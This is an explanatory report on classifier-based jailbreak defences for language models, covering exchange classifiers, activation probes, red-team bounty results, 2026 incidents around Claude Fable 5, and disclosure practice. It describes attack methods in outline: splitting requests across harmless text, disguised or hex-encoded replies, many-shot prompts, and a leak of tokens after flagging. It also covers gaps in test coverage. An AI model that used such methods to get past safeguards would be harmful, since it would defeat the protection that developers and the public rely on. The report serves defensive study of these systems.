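This version increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists and their students. When the classifiers covered the wider range of weapons from the first test, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The paid participants never attacked the improved classifiers directly, so these results are weaker evidence about determined human attackers.

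If the system stops a reply while the model is writing it, the user may already have read something harmful. In a test of about 10,000 attacks, the system let too much harmful text through in 1.17% of cases before stopping the reply.

### A cheaper system that reads the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the design with separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could spread a request across harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its reply in a way that only the prompt explained. These methods also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply.

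The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This makes disguised replies easier to recognise, but the decision can once again depend on how the user wrote the question. The exchange classifier also used 50% more computation than the older design, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

Their final system first applies a probe to internal activity that the protected model has already computed. At each token, the probe calculates a weighted sum of this activity, using learned weights. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents one misleading word from triggering it. In an example with open-weight models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

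If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it too. The system then combines the scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check. Because these exchanges are checked again rather than refused automatically, the probe can be sensitive without blocking many harmless requests. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first classifier checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject, such as biology, rather than whether it looks like a jailbreak.

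The table compares four systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
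| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. The final system used about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as it had in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because so few flaws were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

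Most of the drop in refusals came from changes other than the new structure. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### How far these tests cover hex and many-shot attacks

Neither study gives a separate success rate for hex or for many-shot prompts. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block both attempts to set up coded communication and requests for replies that nobody could understand without the prompt. Participants in their test tried encodings and prompts with a few examples, but the most successful reports relied mainly on harmless-sounding rewordings and very long answers, which could score well without being very useful.

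The many-shot attack did not appear in these successful reports, and Sharma and colleagues name it among the attacks that an output classifier helps to stop. Participants had a financial reason to use it if it worked, so its absence is some evidence that the filters were effective against it. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers do not report how many people tried the attack with hundreds of examples.

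Long prompts are a gap in the 2026 experiments on probes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks, they limited the text to 20,000 tokens, while the longest many-shot prompts in the 2024 study had nearly 70,000. People attacking the complete system may have used longer prompts, but the paper does not break down those results by length.

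The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. A hex-encoded request for help with fraud would get past a filter for chemical weapons even if the filter decoded it correctly. Blocking it would then depend on the model's training or another filter.

### Jailbreak resistance in the models of 2026

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, and three days later announced that the US government had ordered it to restrict foreign nationals' access. To comply, Anthropic had to suspend the model for all customers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with cyberattacks.

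Anthropic disagreed with the order. It said that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, but that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. The Center for AI Safety objected that Anthropic had judged the same model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way around them would be a serious risk.

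Fable 5 returned with a new classifier around 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases. This result covers only one known technique, and a filter can block nearly every instance of an attack its developers have studied without stopping new attacks.

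Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and it expected the model's classifiers to block some harmless requests. The classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

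By November, Anthropic was offering its newest model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. This is one way to reduce the disruption that false alarms cause specialists without weakening the filters for everyone else. The product name also matters in reports of jailbreak tests, since the two could give very different results.

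Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the filters were holding back releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

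The pause on releases is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a way to gain time for security and alignment. The pause on releases shows that Anthropic considered its filters inadequate for stronger models, although it had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Filters that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for a successor that could do more harm when an attack succeeds.

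Government evaluators have tested some of these safeguards, but the published results are limited. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking versions of their system, but do not report what either found. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety wrote that US officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Outsiders therefore depend more on companies' own reports and on independent tests such as Franco's, in which simple fixed techniques almost never worked on Fable 5.

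### How developers receive reports

Anthropic briefed other AI companies in confidence before it published the many-shot attack in 2024. The attack worked on models from several companies, and the briefing gave them time to prepare. A flaw in one company's filter has to be handled differently, because only that company can fix it.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the programme that tested its 2025 classifiers, and later raised the maximum reward for one report from $15,000 to $35,000. It also reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Such a programme gives people little reason to report an isolated success like Figueroa's hex request to ChatGPT, even if it is a sign of a wider weakness.

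The 2025 programme also exposed a fault in the software around the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that the software had sent up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the output classifier flagged it. Testing the classifiers separately would not have revealed this fault.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure programme, so the Adversa AI researchers could not use it to report their findings about Gemini. They contacted xAI about Grok on 3 June 2026 and tried twice more in August. According to SecurityWeek, they had received no response when they published. Google's exclusion may save its security staff from handling many reports of single bad replies, but it also removes an official way to report attacks that get past its filters.
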